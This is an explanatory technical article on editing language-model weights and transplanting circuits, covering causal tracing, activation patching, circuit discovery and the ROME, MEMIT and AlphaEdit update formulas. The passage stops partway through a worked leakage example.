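# Editing Model Weights and Transplanting Circuits: Methods, Validation and Side Effects

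## What it means to edit weights or move a circuit

Weight editing changes a small, chosen part of a trained neural network to alter one fact or behaviour, without training the network again. Circuit transplantation does this by copying the weights that carry a behaviour from one trained model (the source model) into another (the target model). Weights are the numbers inside a network that determine how it turns an input into an output. A toy network may have a few thousand, and a large one has many billions. Training normally sets them all together through many tiny adjustments, without anyone deciding what a single weight should be. Editing and transplantation deliberately change some of them afterwards.

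### Inside a transformer

Researchers have done most of this work on language models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Both layers read the vector at a token's position, compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If h_l is the vector after block l, then

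h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the attention layer's contribution and m_l the MLP layer's. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the model's prediction of what comes next.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so each layer's output remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. An edit to a single matrix in block 10 can therefore affect every later block, including those unrelated to the target fact or behaviour.

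An attention layer consists of several heads that move information between positions. A head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it reads from them and what it writes at the new position. Each head adds its result to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer, which makes a head a natural unit to transplant from one model to another.

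### The MLP layer as a memory

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that much of the later editing work builds on. They write the layer as

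FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer compares the input x with every key, and f sets negative matches to zero, which leaves a coefficient for each key. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's coefficient and sums the results to produce the output. A key and its value together act as a rule of the form "if the input matches this pattern, add this vector".

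Geva and colleagues tested whether real keys behave this way by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 text fragments that triggered it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to descriptions of television shows.

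The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the actual next token of its key's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, and in the lower ten layers it almost never did. The upper-layer rate is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a simple lookup table would produce. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was one that none of its memories favoured individually. Correcting a fact by finding a single neuron that stores it is therefore likely to be difficult.

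Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use a slightly different reading, and it is the one that suits editing better. They look only at the layer's second matrix, W. The key k is now the whole pattern of neuron activity that enters W, and the value is the vector v = Wk that comes out. One matrix can store many such pairs at once, at least approximately. (These keys and values have no connection with the key and value matrices inside attention heads. The names just happen to clash.)

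A toy case with two-dimensional keys shows what this makes possible, and also where it goes wrong. Suppose the key for "Space Needle" is k₁ = (1, 0), and W turns it into a vector v_S that leads the model to answer "Seattle". To make the model answer "Paris", an editor wants v_P to come out instead, and can get it by adding a correction to the matrix:

Δ = (v_P − v_S) k₁ᵀ

Now (W + Δ)k₁ = v_P, as intended. A second key at right angles to the first, k₂ = (0, 1), gives Δk₂ = 0, so whatever W stored under k₂ does not change. A third key, k₃ = (0.8, 0.6), might belong to another Seattle landmark. Its overlap with k₁ is 0.8, so its output also receives 80% of the correction, which is unintended. Real keys have thousands of dimensions and related subjects tend to have overlapping keys, so an editor has to find a correction that changes the output for one key while changing the outputs for others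 as little as possible.

### Circuits and superposition

Many behaviours need more than one component. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the induction circuit, which continues repeated text and which Elhage and colleagues found in a small model. If a passage contains "Mr Dursley" (split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley") and later reaches "Mr D", the model should predict "urs". An attention head in an earlier layer records, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a later head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "urs".

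The example also shows why moving a circuit is harder than moving a part. The later head reads information that the earlier head writes, and that information will be missing if the later head is moved alone into a model with no counterpart of the earlier one.

Circuits are hard to cut out because neurons often respond to several unrelated features, an arrangement called superposition, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, a German magazine report on an experimental OpenAI model with a more readable structure, concludes that one cannot simply match parts of an ordinary model to particular abilities. Neurons also have to share the dimensions of the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count a hundred neurons in the layers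 below for every dimension available to carry their output. An editor who changes a neuron or a direction for one purpose is therefore quite likely to change something that also serves others.

### Four interventions that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field describe several operations in similar words ("patching", "steering", "grafting", "editing"), and the differences decide what a result can show.

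| Intervention | What it changes | Source of the new numbers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing activations | Vectors inside the model during a run | Another run, or a vector the researcher supplies | Only while someone keeps intervening |
| Weight edit | A small, chosen set of weights | A formula, or an editor's decision | Until someone changes the weights again |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, some layers, or small added matrices | Gradient descent on training examples | Until someone changes the weights again |
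| Circuit transplantation | The weights of chosen components | A source model | Until someone changes the weights again |

Meng and colleagues use the first two in sequence. To locate a fact, they add noise to the vectors for the subject's name in the prompt, then restore one internal activation at a time and check whether the model gives the right answer again. This is a form of activation patching, and it leaves the model unchanged. They edit the weights only after this step.

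Transplanting a component and inserting its activations look even more alike, but only a transplanted component has to work inside the new model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copied an attention head's query, key, value and output matrices from a fully trained model into the same head of an earlier training checkpoint, which did worse than chance on the task. The earlier model then computed the head's activations from its own inputs, whereas an inserted activation would have been computed in advance. In models of three sizes, the transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model.

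The border between editing and fine-tuning is less sharp than the table suggests. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new examples. Gradient descent works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then takes many small steps that way. A popular variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, also adds a small correction and uses gradient descent to find a target output vector. But it then calculates the weight change with a formula and applies it to one matrix that the researchers picked in advance, whereas fine-tuning uses gradient descent to change the weights themselves.

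One difficulty specific to transplantation is that two models can do the same thing with differently arranged weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections to the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged. Similarly, rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream doesn't change the model's behaviour. So neuron 12 in one model may do the same job as neuron 907 in another, and a component copied without adjustment may read and write in directions that mean something else in the second model. This problem mostly doesn't arise between two checkpoints from one training run, but with separately trained models, someone must first work out how their parts correspond.

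### What counts as success, and why people want it

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) defines network editing as changing what a trained network does on a specific input or concept "while leaving the rest intact". A transplant must meet the same two conditions, changing the target behaviour and keeping everything else the same.

It is much easier to test whether an edit changed the intended fact than whether it left everything else unchanged. A handful of prompts will show whether the model now puts the Space Needle in Paris, and a few more will show whether it does so under other wordings, which researchers call generalisation. Tests can only sample the model's other behaviour, usually with related prompts whose answers should not change, such as the location of other Seattle landmarks. The share of those answers that stay the same measures specificity.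 It is also debatable which answers should change. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then presumably it is in France, so a model that still puts it in the United States has kept an answer that the edit should arguably have changed.

The reasons for editing weights or moving circuits are mostly practical. Facts change, and retraining a large model whenever an office-holder resigns is impractical. Models also memorise passages of training text, some of them private or copyrighted, and a developer may need to remove a particular passage. Some models have faults that developers can trace to a few components. A new version of a model sometimes loses a skill that the old one had. *Beyond Learning* (2026) addresses this last problem by transplanting modules from a stronger model into a weaker one without training, and at best doubled the weaker model's score when the two came from different generations.

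### From knowledge editors to AI editors

The idea of a matrix as a store of associations dates to work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972, but editing factual knowledge in language models is much more recent. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on new facts while limiting how far any weight could move. In 2021, De Cao and colleagues introduced a dedicated editor called KE, and Mitchell and colleagues introduced another called MEND. Both train a second network to predict how the first network's weights should change to incorporate a new fact. They treat the model largely as a black box, since they don't require knowing where the fact is stored.

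In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which instead starts by tracing where a model recalls a fact, then uses the key-value interpretation to write a replacement there. In their measurements, earlier methods lost either generalisation or specificity, while ROME kept a good level of both. A successor, MEMIT, extended the approach from single facts to large batches.

Until recently, a person designed the procedure in every case. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and three colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write another network's weights itself, which they call weight-space programming. According to Ahmed's (2026) summary in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, in the most striking case Astra changed 131,072 of a language model's 0.8 billion weights, and the model's score on a set of mathematics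 problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

It is unclear how much AI editors understand of what they change. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks the ability to edit probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people. Ahmed gave a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, the raw weights of small image classifiers and found that its arithmetic was accurate, but that its account of what the networks did depended heavily on guessing a famous dataset. Ahmed did not test editing, though, and an edit can work even if the editor doesn't understand the network. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) examined the edits such AI editors write and found that the sparsest were key-value changes to a few MLP units, which resemble the kind of memory Geva and colleagues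 described six years earlier.

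## Finding the weights that carry a behaviour

A model's weights aren't labelled by function, so to choose a small set to edit, researchers change activations during a run, see which changes affect the answer, and infer which weights matter. This inference can be wrong because an activation shows what information is present at some point in the model, but the weights that produced it may lie in any earlier layer.

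### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the method by which Meng and colleagues add noise to a subject's name and restore one activation at a time. It compares three kinds of run. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The corrupted run adds the noise, and each restored run also puts back one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. With P as the probability of the correct answer, two differences matter:

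total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

An activation with a large indirect effect carries much of what the noise destroyed.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. When the researchers held the MLP layers in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so information from those layers apparently had to pass through the middle MLP layers to affect the answer.

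From this, Meng and colleagues proposed a simple circuit for recalling knowledge, in which the middle MLP layers add what the model knows about a subject at the last token of its name, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Tracing produces a map of tokens against layers, and each cell takes roughly one run, so a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL needs about 480. The map also depends on choices that have little to do with the fact being traced. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that the noise is unlike anything the model saw in training and could give illusory results, and that the common practice of restoring several adjacent layers together can inflate the peaks. The wording of the prompt also affects the map. Benz,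 Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with a second and layer 20 with a third. They tried only a few prompts, but an editor who has to pick one layer would pick a different one for each of these three.

### Activation patching

Most activation patching today uses a second prompt instead of the noise used in causal tracing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart and measures how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every MLP layer shows which of them carry the difference between the two landmarks.

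The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. If it is an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the experiment would show where the model represents the language. The experiment can't detect anything the two prompts share, such as the request for a location.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B both work. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still broken, but breaking either one in the clean run makes the answer wrong. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and breaking just one has no effect.

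Real models contain backups of this second kind. In a standard test called indirect object identification, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If researchers disable an attention head that supplies the name, another head partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the original head look less than a third as important as it was.

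A successful restoration can also lead an editor to the wrong weights. An activation restored at layer 20 includes the results of every earlier layer from the clean run, so it may bring back the answer even if the weights at layer 20 contributed little to it.

### From components to circuits

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The ACDC algorithm patches the edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the model's output. It can rediscover circuits previously found by hand, but it needs a great many runs, and the number of edges grows much faster than the number of components.

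Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward run, the step that computes gradients in training. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, meaning how fast the answer's score responds to a very small change there:

estimated effect ≈ (change in activation) × (gradient of the score)

The estimate fails when the score doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 and the score is max(0, activation − 1). The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs. In this example the gradient is 0 for the first third of the range and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 2.

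Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that edge attribution identified circuits better than ACDC, even though it takes less compute and only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. They recommend running edge attribution first and then using ACDC on the edges that remain. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), however, the linear estimate can miss important interactions between components.

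Whichever method supplies the scores, the researcher averages them over many examples and keeps the highest-ranked edges. These edges form a circuit, though not necessarily the only one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits found by EAP-IG with those found by another scoring method. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

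### Testing a circuit: necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives without the rest of the model. Researchers test for both by ablating components, which means leaving the weights unchanged but replacing the components' activations with zeros, their average values or values from another prompt.

Sufficiency usually takes the form of a faithfulness score:

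faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. If m is 4 in the full model, 3 with only the circuit working, and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.75.

A necessity test needs a control, since removing parts of a model tends to damage it. Li and Subramani remove an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types and count only the additional damage from removing the circuit. Sufficiency tests can also overstate how well a circuit works, because researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

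### Circuits in weight-sparse models

The clearest passes come from models trained to have simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and fewer ways to mix unrelated features.

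The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could do each task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance, while ablating only the nodes in the circuit severely reduced it.

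The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a stray bracket in a comment, or a very long list, would fool the model. Both fooled the whole model as well as the isolated circuit, which is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism than ablation alone could have provided.

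Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and use than ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. On one common chip, the H100, the block-multiplying hardware is about 16 times faster than everything else. Training also has to calculate updates for weights that it will then set to zero, because any of them might be kept at the next step. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They have begun to train "bridges" between the two kinds of model, but for now anyone editing a large language model has to work with tangled circuits.

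### Does location tell an editor where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose the MLP layer that ROME edits. If their reasoning is right, edits to a particular fact should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J already produced correctly. They traced each fact, used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers, and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the maximum possible rise. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range normally edited, but edits at layer 6 still achieved 99% of the possible rise on average. At that layer, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers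 there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages need careful interpretation because edits scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The last layer's failure therefore probably accounts for much of what "choice of layer" explains, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues scored other wordings and neighbouring subjects, and when they used a second model and a second dataset. They then tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer out of a noisy prompt, the last of which closely resembles the tracing procedure. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

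Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. This fits an example from Benz and colleagues, in which a token associated with South Africa does not appear among the original GPT-2 XL's leading candidates for Elon Musk's birthplace until layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the false answer "Germany" already ranks first by layer 24. The edited model gives the intended answer, but apparently does not produce it in the same way as it produced the original fact.

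Later comparisons are mixed, though they mostly favour trying out edits over tracing:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* | GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 2, Gemma 3 | One fixed layer did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) | LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words | Tracing closely matched edit success in LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but not in Dream (0.33) |
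| *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) | Gemma 3 | Layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures |

The multimodal result is the most favourable to tracing across its measures, but it compares tracing with the last three layers, which are a weak baseline. Datta and colleagues made a harder comparison by editing at every layer. On a set of biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer reached 82.6% accuracy and the layer chosen by tracing reached 68.9%. They picked the fixed layer using the test facts, which inflates its score, although layers picked on separate facts also transferred well. *Moir* (2026), a recent editing method, still uses tracing to select its layers.

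A successful edit also doesn't show that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each to make a model more truthful. Five worked as well as a much larger set of heads, and none of the five carried a strong signal of truthfulness before the intervention.

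Tracing helped establish that MLP layers and the subject's last token are good targets for editing facts. It is much less reliable for choosing which layer to edit, so it is better to try several and measure the results. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most of the evidence concerns facts, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to other behaviours.

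### Circuits that overlap and circuits that change

An edit confined to a circuit will leave other abilities unaffected only if those abilities don't depend on the same components. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. They removed each task's circuit and measured the damage to performance on all six.

With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The second scoring method gave a gap of 5.4 points. The gaps are small because the circuits overlap. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. A necessity test would not reveal this overlap, because a component that every task depends on would pass the test for each task.

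Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for the larger components. An editor can therefore choose larger components, which are used throughout the task but also in many others, or neurons, which are used for little else but cover only part of the task.

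The wording of a task can change the circuit too. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or domain, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

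High faithfulness on a varied dataset does not rule this problem out. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, the search returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found separately for each task scored close to zero or below on the other task's examples, so the mixed search had apparently merged two mechanisms.

However, circuits with different components can do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits' components differed, but the circuits worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Comparing lists of components is therefore a poor way to tell whether two circuits do different things. The failures that Rai and colleagues report are better evidence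 of a real difference, because they ran each circuit on the other's examples.

Confining an edit to a circuit doesn't limit which behaviours it changes. If the circuit was found using a single wording of a prompt, the edit may miss the mechanism that handles another wording, and a backup component may restore a behaviour that the editor meant to remove. If the circuit includes whole MLP layers, editing them can affect unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani switched off entire components, so their figures don't predict how much damage an edit like ROME's would do, since it makes a small correction aimed at one key. Their results are still a good reason to run the candidate circuit on several wordings, and to ablate it and test unrelated tasks, before changing any weights.

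## Rewriting a fact with a calculated update

Once an editor has picked an MLP layer, most of the remaining work is linear algebra. ROME, MEMIT and a later method called AlphaEdit all add a correction Δ to the layer's second matrix, W, so that the subject's key k produces a new value v. The required change in output is

r = v − Wk

Many corrections satisfy Δk = r. The methods use different ones, and so differ in how they affect W's outputs for all other keys.

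### Finding the key and the value

To get ROME's key, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and record the input to W at the name's last token. This input varies with the words before the name, so they average it over 20 randomly generated openings. Without the openings, ROME's overall score (which combines efficacy, generalisation and specificity) fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

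The value is harder to get, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris" at a given layer. Meng and colleagues search for it by gradient descent. They freeze all the weights, treat the MLP output at the subject's last token as a free vector z, and adjust z to reduce

L(z) = −log P(new answer | prompt) + D(predictions with z, original predictions)

The first term, averaged over the random openings, falls as "Paris" becomes more likely after "The Space Needle is in downtown". D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" with and without the new vector, which discourages the search from changing what the model describes the Space Needle as. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and the resulting z is used as v. A complete edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

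Even with the second term, an edit can make the model describe the subject as a different kind of thing. When the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift". After the same edit, the larger GPT-J still described Sonic Drift 2 as a game.

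The texts used to compute the key end at the subject's name, so the key identifies the Space Needle but contains nothing about the question. The value therefore has to encode both the relation and the answer, and the correction takes effect whenever the name appears, whatever words follow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that this encourages a bare association between name and answer, and they found that edited models gave the new answer even after "is not". Edits also work in only one direction. A prompt that names the city and asks for its landmark produces a different key, so it needs a separate edit.

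### ROME: one fact in one matrix

ROME's derivation treats W as the best least-squares fit to the pairs that the layer stored in training. If the columns of K are the old keys and those of V are their values, the best fit satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible while satisfying Ŵk = v exactly. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, gives

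ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which is fortunate because nobody has a list of what the layer stores:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of C, and choosing Λ so that the new key gives exactly the new value, yields the update:

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Minimising the total squared change in the old keys' outputs gives the same formula, so the formula doesn't depend on training having found a perfect fit.

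The update is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Every key's output therefore moves along the same direction, r, and only the amount varies. For any other key q,

Δq = r × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction on the right measures leakage. It is 1 for the edited key and ideally 0 for everything else.

C measures how strongly ordinary keys point along each direction. It is proportional to the keys' covariance, computed without subtracting the mean, and its overall scale cancels out of the formula. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys taken from all tokens in Wikipedia articles, not just names.

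ROME's weighting by C shifts the leakage towards directions that ordinary text uses less, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose ordinary keys use the first dimension more heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let k = (1, 1). Without C, the update would be r times the row (0.5, 0.5), and the outputs for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each change by 0.5r. With C, the row becomes (0.2, 0.8), so the output for (1, 0) changes by only 0.2r and the output for (0, 1) changes by 0.8r.

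Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false statements, with rewordings and prompts about related subjects. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one for essentially all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rewordings. On related subjects, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer did equally well on the edited prompts but scored 40.4% on related subjects.

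### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME's exact constraint becomes a problem when there are thousands of facts to change. Satisfying them all exactly would probably produce conflicts or severe damage, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026). MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, instead minimises the total squared error on old and new pairs together:

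Σ_old |Ŵk − v|² + Σ_new |Ŵk − v|²

Let K₁ hold the new keys and R the changes they require. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation that W already satisfies, as before, gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, except that its scale now affects the update. It equals λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary keys, so λ is roughly the number of ordinary keys weighed against the new ones. λ is typically set to 15,000.

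For a single edit, the formula reduces to

Δ = r kᵀC₀⁻¹ / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

This update has the same form as ROME's but makes only s/(1 + s) of the required change. The output moves 90% of the way to its target if s is 9, and half way if s is 1. Raising λ makes s smaller, which protects old associations but weakens new ones. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, specificity rose steadily with λ while efficacy and generalisation fell, and the overall score was best when λ was around 10,000.

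MEMIT also divides the work between several layers, on the grounds that smaller changes to each matrix are safer. Gradient descent now looks for a target z for the residual stream at the last of these layers, L. The lowest layer is edited first, and each layer l aims to supply

share of layer l = (z − h_L) / (L − l + 1)

where h_L is the current residual stream at layer L. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 aims for a sixth of the gap. The algorithm then measures what remains, and layer 4 aims for a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 aims for everything left. If every layer delivers its share, all six contribute equally. The repeated measurement is essential, since dividing the original gap by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would add up to 2.45 times the intended change. It also allows later layers to make up for earlier ones that fell short.

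MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, reaching 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalisation, but specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, ended at about 50% on all three measures. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, probably because of its exact constraint. The MEMIT run took 7.4 hours, including 6.5 hours to find the target vectors one at a time.

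### AlphaEdit: keeping the update away from protected keys

In MEMIT, old associations can still give way if the new ones pull hard enough. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule this out for a chosen set of protected keys, K₀. They build a projector P, a matrix that removes from a vector any part lying in directions the protected keys use. Since PK₀ = 0, an update of the form ΔP cannot change the outputs for those keys:

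(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The remaining task is to fit the new facts using only updates of this form. AlphaEdit minimises

|(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔP|² + |ΔPK_p|²

The first term fits the new values V₁, the second keeps the update small, and the third limits changes to the keys of earlier edits, K_p. The solution is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Apart from the term for earlier edits, this formula differs from MEMIT's in that P appears throughout and the identity matrix I replaces C₀.

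To find P, Fang and colleagues calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how large the protected keys' components are in that direction. An exact guarantee would need eigenvalues of zero, but hardly any are zero because the 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions of the space. The researchers therefore keep every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01. The protected keys can still have small components in these directions, so an edit can slightly change their outputs.

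In its developers' tests, AlphaEdit had 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% specificity after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in successive batches of 100, while MEMIT had 65.7% and 51.6%. The gap was smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT also achieved high efficacy.

ROME and MEMIT protected existing knowledge before AlphaEdit did. They penalize changes that affect ordinary keys, whereas AlphaEdit tries to prevent them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, state that neither ROME nor MEMIT explicitly constrains its effect on other facts. This is true only of their simplified formulas, which omit C from ROME and replace MEMIT's C₀ with a multiple of the identity.

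### A worked example of leakage

Let W be the two-dimensional identity matrix, so that every output equals its key, and let C be the identity as well. An editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 1). The output must change by r = (−1, 1), and ROME's update is r times the row (1, 0).

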